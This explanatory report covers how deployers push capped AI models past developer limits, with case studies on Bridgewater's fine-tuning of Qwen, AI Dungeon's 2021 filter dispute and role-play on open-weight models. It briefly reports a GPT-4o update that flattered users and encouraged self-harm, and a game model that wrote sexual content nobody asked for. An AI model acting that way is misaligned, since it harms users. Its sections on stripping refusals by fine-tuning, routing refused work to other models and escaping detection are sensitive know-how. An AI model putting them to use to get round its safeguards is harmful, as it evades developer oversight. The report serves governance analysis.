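# How deployers push deliberately limited AI systems past their limits

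## What a capped AI system is and how deployers extend one

A capped AI system is one whose developer has deliberately limited what it can or will do. The developer is the organisation that trained and released the original model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta in the United States or Alibaba in China. Some limits keep a model from helping with weapons or break-ins, and others keep it off subjects that would embarrass the company or draw a regulator's attention. People and companies who build on these models often gain by making them do more, and sometimes a limit prevents this.

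A deployer is a person or organisation that builds on or modifies someone else's model, for its own use or for its customers. A hospital, an investment fund, an army and a teenager writing a game can all be deployers. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) use a narrower term, "downstream developer", for anyone who modifies someone else's model. They estimate that there are thousands of these developers and expect the number to grow, because modifying a model takes far less capital than building one. The original developers also lack the capacity and industry knowledge to adapt a model to every industry. The number of organisations using Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify them, grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

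A capped model is one whose developer deliberately limited what it can or will do. A large model may answer chemistry questions poorly because its developer removed chemistry from its training text or trained it to decline. A small model that runs on a phone may answer just as poorly because it has too little capacity or saw too little text. Teaching the small model chemistry improves a weak model, while getting the large one to answer undoes its developer's choice. Undoing that choice doesn't necessarily cause harm, since a toxicologist and a poisoner may want the same answer. Williams and colleagues looked for verified cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm and found them "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification was to blame.

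### How training works

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that turns an input text into an output text through many layers of calculation. These numbers are called parameters, and most of them are weights, each of which sets the strength of one connection in the network. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

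Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains the model further on smaller sets of examples and rewards the outputs that people prefer, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The developer then adds other software around the model, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block certain inputs or outputs. ChatGPT, for example, is the system built around the model GPT-5.

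Developers don write a model's knowledge in by hand, so there is no entry on poisons that they could simply delete. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. This is why the stage at which a developer sets a limit matters so much.

### Withheld, suppressed and gated abilities

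A withheld ability is one the model lacks because the developer left the relevant data out of training or removed the ability later. For example, if a developer excluded every text about wild mushrooms from a cooking assistant's training data, the assistant could at best guess which ones are safe to pick. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, ranks such filtering among the most durable defences available, since a downstream user cannot reactivate something the model never learned. Casper and colleagues judge that filtering is effective when developers remove whole scientific fields, but much less so against narrow topics or simple tendencies such as rudeness. Removing an ability after training seems weaker still. According to Tse and colleagues, fine-tuning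 on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading removal methods.

A suppressed ability is one the model still has but that its developer trained it not to use, usually by teaching it to refuse requests. For example, a chatbot that learned to pick locks from locksmiths' manuals may refuse to explain how, even to a man locked out of his own shed. The knowledge is still in the model's parameters, and a small number of training examples can be enough to stop the refusals.

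A gated ability is one the model has but that the developer's service offers only to approved users. A pharmacy chatbot might give overdose thresholds to registered pharmacists and send everyone else to a helpline. OpenAI does something similar for computer security, and its help page for GPT-5.5 lists three levels of access. The default version helps anyone with secure programming, while verified defenders get looser safeguards for work such as analysing malicious software. A version called GPT-5.5-Cyber supports authorised attacks on a client's own systems, and OpenAI pairs it with stronger identity checks and account controls. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the approach as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets to use them. Gating only works while the developer runs the model, because anyone with a private copy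 of the parameters can use the ability without approval.

Some limits are set only by the licence or terms of use. These forbid the deployer to use the model for, say, legal advice or surveillance, although the model can do the task and would not refuse. Such limits vary from model to model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as of January 2026. Only 21.2 per cent referred to an acceptable use policy, while 61.4 per cent carried permissive open-source licences, which grant broad rights and leave little room for restrictions on use.

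Even where a restriction exists, a court may not uphold it. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that a licence depends on copyright in the thing it licenses, and that model parameters probably can't be copyrighted. When they wrote, no developer had sought damages or an injunction over such terms, and the only enforcement they found was that some accounts had been suspended. But *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that private companies will probably comply anyway because of the legal risk. Anonymous hobbyists have much less reason to comply.

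### What changes when anyone can download the parameters

A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or a partner. The deployer sends it text and gets text back, but has no access to the parameters. The developer can therefore check who the customer is, watch for misuse, close an account, patch the model or withdraw it. Casper and colleagues give an example from April 2025, when outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version.

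An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded over three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI cannot recall copies already downloaded. Anyone who has a copy can switch off any filter that came with it, train it further and pass the result on, without the developer seeing any of this.

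Most reasons for wanting a copy of an open-weight model have nothing to do with limits. A clinic can keep patient records on its own machines, and researchers can adapt a model to a language that big companies neglect. But a deployer who dislikes the limits on a hosted model can also often switch to an open-weight one without losing much quality. Bengio and colleagues put leading closed models less than a year ahead of leading open-weight ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at only several months.

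### Fine-tuning, ensembles and scaffolds

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data, for instance a few thousand of a law firm's past contracts. It changes the model's parameters, so the deployer needs either a copy of them or a developer who offers fine-tuning as a service. Developers can withdraw that service. According to OpenAI's schedule of retirements, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Fine-tuning is the usual way to bring back a suppressed ability, but it can also do so by accident. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary, harmless datasets have weakened a model's safety training.

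An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, or of several runs of one model. A deployer might ask the same question twenty times and keep the most common answer, or have a second model pick the best of the twenty. This requires only the outputs, so it works with both hosted and open-weight models, and it helps most when the answers can be checked. Ensembles can also get around refusals. If one model declines part of a job, the deployer can give that part to another model that accepts it.

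A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps without changing its parameters. It might let the model search the web, run the code it has written, read the error message and try again. Scaffolds also work on both kinds of model, but they matter most for withheld abilities, because a tool can supply during use what the developer left out of training. With a searchable field guide, for example, the cooking assistant can answer questions about mushrooms. Tse and colleagues make the same point about hazardous information and conclude that developers should not rely on filtering alone.

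These techniques all cost little compared with the original training. Williams and colleagues draw on work by Tom Davidson and others, who estimated how much extra training computation a developer would need to match the gain from each technique. Most of the techniques would take more than five times the original amount to match, and many would take more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than one per cent as much as the original training.

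### The deployer's calculation

Whether a deployer will remove a limit comes down, roughly, to a comparison. Removal pays when

expected gain > cost of modification + (chance of detection × penalty).

The cost of modification, or recovery cost, is the computation, data and skill needed to restore the missing ability. Developers try to raise it by increasing tamper resistance, the degree to which a limit survives changes to the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make the work difficult.

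The chance of detection depends mainly on where the model runs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Anthropic said the purpose was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. By April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to catch such attempts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Detection on this scale is possible only because every exchange passes through the developer's computers, and in this case it came after the exchanges had taken place. With a downloaded model, the chance of detection is close to zero unless the deployer publishes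 the result or an insider talks.

Deployers mostly face light penalties. Gizmodo, covering a later round of distillation complaints, noted that the alleged conduct breached terms of service but was not definitively illegal. A deployer can lose its account, and a company with a reputation to protect can lose customers or end up in court.

Suppose, using invented figures, that undoing a certain limit costs 100 dollars and that the chance of detection is 2 per cent for an open-weight model and 50 per cent for a hosted one. If caught, the fund loses 5 million dollars in legal costs and business, and the army loses 10 million because it must replace a supplier.

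| Deployer and model | Expected gain | Cost of modification | Chance × penalty | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, open-weight | $40 | $100 | $0 | −$60 |
| Fund, open-weight | $2,000,000 | $100 | $100,000 | +$1,899,900 |
| Fund, hosted | $2,000,000 | $100 | $2,500,000 | −$500,100 |
| Army, open-weight | $50,000,000 | $100 | $200,000 | +$49,799,900 |
| Army, hosted | $50,000,000 | $100 | $5,000,000 | +$44,999,900 |

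The 100-dollar cost of removal deters only the hobbyist, and nothing in this example deters the army. The cost is negligible for the fund, but the risk of getting caught deters it on the hosted model. To deter the fund from modifying the open-weight model by cost alone, the developer would have to make removal about 19,000 times as expensive.

The cost of removing a limit also deters the hobbyist less than it seems to. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might modify a model into four tiers: ordinary users who change nothing themselves, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of a developer. They stress that the tiers interact. Once one capable team has stripped a limit and published the result, an ordinary user can download it. The hobbyist's cost then falls from 100 dollars to almost nothing, so a gain of 40 dollars exceeds it.

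The comparison leaves some things out. A deployer who wears away a limit by accident hasn't weighed anything, and some hobbyists enjoy the work and would pay to do it. The comparison also omits model size. The largest open-weight models need so much computation to run and fine-tune that, for now, Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the risk from malicious modification. The comparison is still useful for deciding what to ask when a deployer extends a capped system. Who set the limit, and was the capability withheld, suppressed, gated or only restricted in writing? Did the deployer get past the limit or merely improve a weak model, and what did they gain if they got past it? What could the developer see or do once the work had begun?

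## Trading: Bridgewater trains an open model on its investors' judgements

In June 2026 Bridgewater, an American hedge fund, reported that it had trained an open-weight model to sort financial documents more accurately than any commercial model it tested. The fund's research group, AIA Labs, described the work in Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*. Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, sells the training service that Bridgewater used.

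Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was weak at the work Bridgewater wanted it to do, but it had not been deliberately limited in finance. The study therefore measures what a deployer can gain by extending a model's abilities, not how deployers break limits.

*Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Bridgewater's own version of the study, explains why the fund trained the model. All investors have access to the same information, so a fund can beat the market only by judging that information better. Rivals can also rent the same commercial AI models. Bridgewater wants an "artificial investor" that at least matches its human experts at everything they do, and sorting documents is one of the simplest parts of that job.

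### The six tasks

Bridgewater's analysts spend much of their day deciding what is worth reading. For the study, the researchers picked six tasks from this routine. Three call for a yes-or-no judgement:

- whether a news article is relevant to a senior investment professional
- whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading
- whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question

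In two more tasks, the model finds where boilerplate begins, in a document for one and in an email for the other. In the remaining task, it decides whether a research document contains only recurring boilerplate or also some one-off analysis, and finds the last page of any such analysis.

Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain how they do them. In one example, they marked an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland as irrelevant and one about his threat of new tariffs on China as relevant. Both articles mix geopolitics and finance, but the investors judged that markets would take only the tariff threat seriously.

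The main score was accuracy, the share of documents on which a model gave the same answer as Bridgewater's investors. The investors expected at least 80 per cent accuracy before they would trust a system in their daily work. A high score doesn't show that the fund would make better investments.

### From instructions to training

Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50 per cent accuracy with a prompt that simply stated each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and reframed some of the tasks. For example, a small company's stock market debut is clearly financial news but of little interest to an investor who follows whole economies. The models did better when they could label such an article "relevant but uninteresting" instead of choosing between relevant and irrelevant. These changes raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best commercial model reached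 78.2 per cent. Automatic methods for improving the instructions did not raise accuracy further.

The researchers concluded that instructions can convey only what an expert can put into words. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because the model learns from examples of the experts' decisions, but it needs many correct examples. Bridgewater first bought labels from outside vendors who did not use expert labellers, and many of the labels were wrong. Having investors check every document would have been expensive, so the researchers trained a model on the faulty labels and then tested it on the same documents. If the model's answer still differed from a label it had trained on, either the case was hard or the label was wrong. The researchers sent only these cases to the investors. They kept a separate set of documents for the final test.

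They trained Qwen with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. They started with GRPO, a standard method that has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. This alone raised Qwen's accuracy from 44.8 to 73.5 per cent. Three refinements then raised it above the investors' threshold.

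**Interleaving.** A model trains on one batch of examples at a time. The researchers devoted each batch to a single task and rotated through the six tasks, rather than mixing them all within each batch.

The loss function determines how scores turn into changes to the parameters. The researchers switched to one called CISPO, which limits how much any one part of an answer can influence those changes.

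**On-policy distillation.** In this form of distillation, the teacher was an earlier copy of the same model, and the student lost points for drifting away from it:

adjusted score = reward − β × average(log p_student − log p_teacher)

The two p's are the probabilities that the student and teacher assign to the words of the answer, and β sets how heavily drift counts. Every 20 steps, the student became the new teacher if its accuracy on validation documents had reached a new high.

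To see what each refinement contributed, the researchers repeated the training with one part missing each time.

| Version of Qwen3-235B | Average accuracy | Compared with full recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8% | −39.9 points |
| Standard GRPO only | 73.5% | −11.2 |
| Full recipe | 84.7% | |
| Full recipe without interleaving | 72.2% | −12.5 |
| Full recipe without the new loss function | 74.6% | −10.1 |
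| Full recipe without distillation | 72.4% | −12.3 |
| Full recipe without promoting the best student to teacher | 81.6% | −3.1 |

Standard reinforcement learning accounts for about 29 of the 40 points gained, which suggests that a deployer can get most of the improvement from good labels and an ordinary method. Among the refinements, interleaving and distillation mattered most. The full recipe without interleaving did slightly worse than GRPO alone, so the refinements' effects seem to depend on one another.

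### What Bridgewater gained

The best commercial model was wrong on 21.8 per cent of the documents and the trained model on 15.3 per cent, so the trained model made about 30 per cent fewer errors. It also cost 13.8 times less to run per task, which Thinking Machines Lab attributes to its smaller size. That figure excludes the cost of training the model and paying investors to check labels, so the overall saving depends on how many documents a fund processes.

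As The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* pointed out, these numbers come from the companies' own internal evaluation, and both have a commercial interest in the result. The comparison is also out of date, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since June. Bridgewater found that GPT-5.4 cost 43 per cent more than GPT-5.2 and was only marginally more accurate, but one pair of models is weak evidence that progress on these tasks has stalled. A newer commercial model may well beat 84.7 per cent. Bridgewater could respond by training a newer open-weight model on the same labels, which its competitors don't have.

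### Combining forecasts

Bridgewater had already built an ensemble for a different purpose, forecasting events. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which estimates the probability that something will happen by a given date. Ten language-model agents with access to a news search research the question separately, and each produces a probability. A supervisor, also a language model, then looks for points on which the agents disagree and runs further searches to settle them. If the supervisor is highly confident in its revised forecast, the system uses that forecast. Otherwise, it uses the average of the ten, which cancels out some of the random error in single forecasts.

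The last step corrects for excessive caution. Language models tend to hedge towards 50 per cent, probably because of how developers train them on human preferences. The system stretches each forecast away from the middle:

log(p_new / (1 − p_new)) = √3 × log(p / (1 − p))

A forecast of 60 per cent becomes about 67 per cent, and one of 80 per cent becomes about 92. If Alur and colleagues are right about the cause, this adjustment reverses a side effect of a developer's training rather than a limit that anyone chose. A deployer can make it with one line of arithmetic and no access to the parameters.

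The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. These are the results on 498 questions from a public benchmark:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 model | 0.1221 |
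| One agent | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten agents | 0.1140 |
| Ten agents and supervisor, uncorrected | 0.1125 |
| Human superforecasters | 0.1110 |
| Complete system | 0.1076 |

The complete system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The correction for hedging helped more than the supervisor did. Simpler supervisors made the forecasts worse. One that picked the best of the ten forecasts scored 0.1191, worse than a single agent, and one that weighed up the forecasts without further searches scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average. Alur and colleagues found that language models give too much weight to outlying opinions when they combine forecasts in this way.

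For a fund, the more important test is against market prices, because a trader profits only from knowing something the price doesn't already reflect. On 1,610 harder questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, the market price scored 0.111 and Bridgewater's system scored 0.126 (lower is better). But a blend of about two-thirds market price and one-third AI forecast scored 0.106, better than either alone, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the market price didn't. It is less clear whether a fund could trade on that information profitably, because the comparison ignores transaction costs.

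### Scaffolds for trading

The news search is a scaffold, and the forecaster depends on it heavily. When Alur and colleagues tried the system on 64 live questions, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without (lower is better). The score without search is worse than the score for always answering 50 per cent. A model's training data stops at a certain date, so without a tool it has no information about later events.

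Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, compared whole scaffolds in what they call the Agent Market Arena. Every day, AI agents received the same prices and news summaries and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. They traded simulated portfolios at live prices in August and September 2025, in two stocks (Tesla and the drug maker BioMarin) and two cryptocurrencies (bitcoin and ether). The researchers ran each of four agent frameworks with five different models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

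- InvestorAgent, a single agent with a memory of its past decisions
- TradeAgent, which imitates a trading firm, with analysts, researchers who debate their findings, a trader and risk managers
- HedgeFundAgent, in which agents play famous investors and managers combine their advice
- DeepFundAgent, which draws on news, technical analysis and a memory of its earlier portfolios

Qian and colleagues concluded that the framework, the software around the model, affected results more than the model did. With GPT-4.1, for instance, the InvestorAgent framework gained 41 per cent on Tesla while TradeAgent lost 39 per cent. If that holds generally, a deployer could gain more from a better framework than from a stronger model.

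The published returns support this only in part. HedgeFundAgent earned the same returns with all five models, to the second decimal place. The researchers credit its hierarchy of agents with smoothing out differences between models, but identical figures suggest that the choice of model had no effect on its trades. Including it therefore tilts the comparison towards frameworks. Without it, average returns on Tesla still differ more between frameworks (by about 32 percentage points) than between models (about 18), but returns on bitcoin differ more between models (about 10 points) than between frameworks (about 5). Buying Tesla shares at the start and keeping them would have earned 47 per cent, more than any of the agents did.

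*LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment with newer models, also gives reason for caution. It ran simulated trading accounts at live prices for about 30 days in April and May 2026, comparing a single agent with a team of specialised agents under a manager, both using the same model. The team earned 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points more with GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but 4.4 points less with Qwen3-Max, and with all four models it suffered a larger fall from its peak value. With GPT-5.4, the team earned more even though nearly all the work went through a single role. Rankings by return also changed repeatedly during the month. A month or two of returns is too little to establish which scaffold is better, either here or in the Agent Market Arena.

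### How common AI-driven funds are, and how they perform

Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, used regulatory filings, job advertisements and descriptions of funds' strategies to identify who invests with AI. They counted a hedge fund as AI-driven only if its description explicitly mentioned AI techniques for predicting prices and generating trading signals. Such funds made up about 2.7 per cent of the hedge funds in the sample in 2023 and managed about 12 billion dollars in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary of the paper by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The definition leaves out funds that use AI only to support research, so using a document sorter like Bridgewater's would not by itself make a fund AI-driven.

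Before 2017, AI-driven funds beat other hedge funds by about half a percentage point a month. Since then, their advantage has been statistically indistinguishable from zero, even for early adopters. Some of the original edge probably came from the AI, because AI-driven funds also beat other funds under the same management by about 0.35 percentage points a month. When an edge fades like this, funds have a continuing reason to look for something their rivals don't have, such as a model trained on private judgements.

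Much of that record predates modern language models. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) covers the period after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and reports that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 1.8 to 3.5 per cent a year higher than those that didn't. Abnormal returns are returns beyond what a fund's market exposure would predict. For a billion-dollar fund, that would be 18 to 35 million dollars a year, far more than the invented 2 million in the earlier example of a deployer's calculation. However, smaller and younger hedge funds saw no significant gain, and the paper attributes the benefit partly to the AI specialists that successful funds employ.

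### What developers' terms allow

Leading developers restrict some financial uses of their hosted models, but mostly to protect individuals. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review any personalised recommendation to buy, sell or hold a particular investment before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. That individual must also know that AI was involved. The policy exempts internal research and business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual, which covers most of what a fund would do with a model in-house.

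OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require a licensed professional to be involved when an AI tool gives other people tailored advice that needs a licence. They also prohibit automating high-stakes actions without human review if those actions materially affect a person's interests, and list "financial activities and credit" among the sensitive areas. This rule might cover a fund that traded its clients' money with no human review, but the wording is unclear. OpenAI clearly wants financial firms as customers, and sells a version of ChatGPT for financial services. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that this version's output is for information only and that users remain responsible for their decisions.

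OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) contains the one outright ban on automated trading, telling users not to automate "stock trading or other investment transactions". The ban applies to ChatGPT agent and its predecessor Operator, so it would not cover a fund that builds its own trading software on OpenAI's models.

Rules about training are more likely to restrict a fund. Anthropic forbids customers to train any AI model on Claude's outputs without authorisation. OpenAI forbids using its models to label, score or select training data for models meant as substitutes for its own. A fund that used GPT instead of its investors to label documents, to save money, would have to check whether its sorter counts as a substitute. OpenAI's *Business terms* have allowed customers to train models that mainly classify data, as long as the models stay in-house.

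Bridgewater's method does not break these rules, since its investors settled the disputed labels and Qwen served as its own teacher. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) permit commercial fine-tuning and do not ban trading or investment use, although customers must also follow the terms of whichever model they train. Thinking Machines reserves the right to monitor what customers do on its service, so a deployer who used it to remove a limit could be detected during training. The terms also let customers download the modified parameters of open models and run them elsewhere, where Thinking Machines cannot monitor them.

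## Text games: AI Dungeon and the move to open models

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched the game in December 2019 and later ran it on OpenAI's GPT-3. In April 2021, under pressure from OpenAI, Latitude began filtering players' stories, and many players were furious. Seven weeks later a rival called NovelAI opened, using an open-weight model that OpenAI did not control.

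The players who left AI Dungeon got away from the limit by changing supplier. Unlike Bridgewater, which trained a model to get better answers, they trained nothing and, at least at first, probably accepted a weaker model.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

The first version of the game ran on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download. About 100,000 people played in the first week, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*, and six weeks later the game had over a million players.

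Some of them soon found that the model wrote sexual scenes fluently, including when nobody had asked for them. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) mentions players who tried to mount a dragon to travel and got a sex scene instead. Latitude added an optional safe mode that blocked certain words. Some players thought this improved the erotic writing, because the model used euphemisms instead.

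In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3 to AI Dungeon, a much larger model that OpenAI offered only as a hosted service. One longtime player told Wired that the jump in storytelling ability was "heavenly". In Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020), Janelle Shane, who writes about AI, said that GPT-3 was noticeably more coherent than its predecessor and had a much larger memory.

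GPT-3 predated the training that teaches today's chatbots to refuse, so the only limits on it were OpenAI's rules and the filters around the model. OpenAI made most customers use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude, whose game it was promoting as an example of what GPT-3 could do.

### The filter of April 2021

OpenAI told Wired that in April 2021 a new monitoring system had caught players prompting the game to write sexual scenes involving children. Latitude gives a different account in *OpenAI and Filters*, saying that it learned early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories and approached OpenAI itself. OpenAI then banned this content and let Latitude choose between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex between adults and fantasy violence. Latitude built its own because it feared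 OpenAI would otherwise shut the game down.

The filter went live in late April with no warning to players. Latitude said on 27 April that the filter covered only sexual content involving minors, but it caught much more. Players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without setting it off. The software also banned some people by mistake, and Latitude's staff began to read flagged stories, including unpublished ones.

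Players were at least as angry that moderators read their stories as they were about the filter's false alarms. Vice covered the dispute that week in *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*. One player, who claimed to have written more than a million words with the game, told Wired that the community felt betrayed. Others feared that the filter would expand to more subjects. The game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6.

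Two leaks made matters worse. A player found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game, and downloaded several hundred thousand of them. In a sample of 188,000, 31 per cent contained words that suggested explicit content. In late May, about 100 excerpts from players' stories appeared on the anonymous forum 4chan. Latitude's *AI Dungeon Guidebook* traces them to a contractor working for a supplier of OpenAI's data-labelling vendor, and says the data was shared without Latitude's knowledge.

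### What different players wanted

Many players wanted violent or sexual fiction about adults. Latitude allowed this before the filter and promised to keep allowing it, so these players objected to false alarms, to strangers reading their stories and to what might come next. OpenAI's own filter would have blocked this fiction altogether.

Other players wanted a longer memory and characters who stayed consistent between chapters, which required a better model. They did not object to the limit itself, and the filter got in their way only when it misfired.

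The filter was aimed at people who sought sexual material about children. The 31 per cent figure covers all explicit stories, so it doesn't show how many people sought material about children. Latitude also flagged some players who hadn't sought it. The company had fine-tuned the model on stories that included unsafe material. Players discovered this material, and Latitude then removed it. It later found that OpenAI's original model had also learned from unsafe data. Latitude admits that it banned some players for passages the model had written unprompted.

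### Why the developers wanted a filter

"This is not the future for AI that any of us want," said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI's computers generated much of the text in AI Dungeon and Latitude sold access to it, so both companies were involved in such stories in a way that nobody is when someone writes one in a private notebook. Some players had also published their stories, so the companies weren't only policing private fantasy.

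Another reason to filter the model's output was to protect players who didn't want sexual content, because the model tended to introduce it unprompted. Within days of the game's launch in 2019, Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton said several players had sent him examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable". Players also noticed early on that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

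Even reading private stories had a rationale. The filter could mistake a reference to an old laptop for a reference to a child, so someone should check its findings before the company bans a customer. Latitude says it had to review stories by hand to comply with OpenAI's policy. Publicly, the company said it still stood for freedom of thought and expression but had "zero tolerance" for sexual content involving minors (quoted in Screen Rant, 2021).

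Latitude stopped reading stories by hand in August 2021. Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon* describes a later policy under which the company encrypts stories, never moderates unpublished ones, and instead limits what the model will write. This addresses much of the privacy complaint while still restricting the model, and Latitude might have chosen a similar policy in April if it had been less hurried.

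### NovelAI and the loss of oversight

NovelAI started on 16 June 2021, according to its *Celebrating 3 Years of Imagined Worlds* (2024). That day it released an experimental version of Sigurd, its second model. Sigurd was a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, according to NovelAI's list of its models. Players could load their old files into NovelAI and continue stories they had begun elsewhere. NovelAI had 40,000 users within three months, according to CoreWeave, which rented it computing power.

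GPT-J came with no rule against the content that OpenAI had banned, so nobody had to break a limit to produce it. NovelAI's fine-tuning also made GPT-J, a fairly weak model, better at fiction. But the move to an open model ended OpenAI's oversight. OpenAI had caught abuse in AI Dungeon and put pressure on Latitude, whereas neither OpenAI nor EleutherAI could see what players wrote on NovelAI. NovelAI could still set rules for its own service, but no model developer could threaten to cut it off.

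Latitude also replaced OpenAI as its main provider and rebuilt the game so that it no longer depended on any single provider.

The filter gave OpenAI more control over what its own model wrote, which is a reasonable goal for a company. It may have done much less to reduce the total amount of abusive material, since anyone determined to write it could use a service that OpenAI didn't supply.

### Other explanations for the move

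Writing quality is a poor explanation for the move to open models, at least for the first few months. The largest version of GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, while Sigurd had 6 billion. The difference players noticed may have been smaller than the difference in size, because fine-tuning on stories would have improved Sigurd's writing and OpenAI also sold smaller versions of GPT-3. But it is unlikely that many people left GPT-3 in June 2021 because GPT-J wrote better.

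Cost is harder to rule out. Latitude paid OpenAI for the text its players generated, while NovelAI could use GPT-J for free and paid only to run it. That may have helped NovelAI offer an attractive price, but it doesn't explain why players revolted the same week the filter appeared.

Privacy is the most serious alternative explanation for why players left, but it can't be fully separated from the filter. Staff read stories because the filter had flagged them, and the excerpts on 4chan came from OpenAI's effort to identify the banned content, so a player who left over privacy was still leaving because of how the companies enforced the limit. The security flaw is the exception, since it would have angered players even without a filter.

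The filter and its enforcement probably set off the move, but the evidence is mostly timing and complaints. The total of 40,000 users doesn't show how many had played AI Dungeon before, let alone why they switched.

### How much open-weight use is role-play

Role-play, in which a person and a model act out a story or a conversation between characters, has since become one of the main uses of open-weight models. The best evidence comes from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Role-play accounted for about 52 per cent of the tokens in open-weight models' traffic, and programming for 15 to 20 per cent. Among Chinese open-weight models, role-play's share was about 33 per cent.

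The researchers did not see the text of the prompts or responses. OpenRouter ran about 0.25 per cent of them, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount, through a Google tool that sorts text by subject. The tool read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. The researchers then combined several of its labels into "role-play", including role-playing games, adult content and some creative dialogue. Errors are likely in both directions. A business prompt that begins by telling the model to act as a tax adviser might count as role-play, and a story that only later turns sexual would probably still count as a game.

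Across open and closed models together, nearly 60 per cent of role-play tokens were labelled as role-playing games, 15.6 per cent as writers' resources and 15.4 per cent as adult content. Even if the adult figure is an underestimate, it would be wrong to treat all role-play as an attempt to escape a filter.

Role-play did shift towards open-weight models during 2025:

| Share of role-play tokens on OpenRouter | May 2025 | Late 2025 |
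|---|---|---|
| Closed models | about 70% | 42% |
| Open-weight models from outside China | 22% | 43% |
| Chinese open-weight models | 8% | about 15% |

The last figure is what remains after subtracting the other two. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models attract role-players partly because content filters constrain them less. But the researchers could not test people's motives, and price could also explain the preference. DeepSeek's V3, a popular open-weight model, cost about 39 cents per million tokens, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 1.94 dollars, a difference that matters to someone who chats for hours. Closed models still handled 42 per cent of the traffic, so a good deal of role-play evidently fits within their limits or gets past them.

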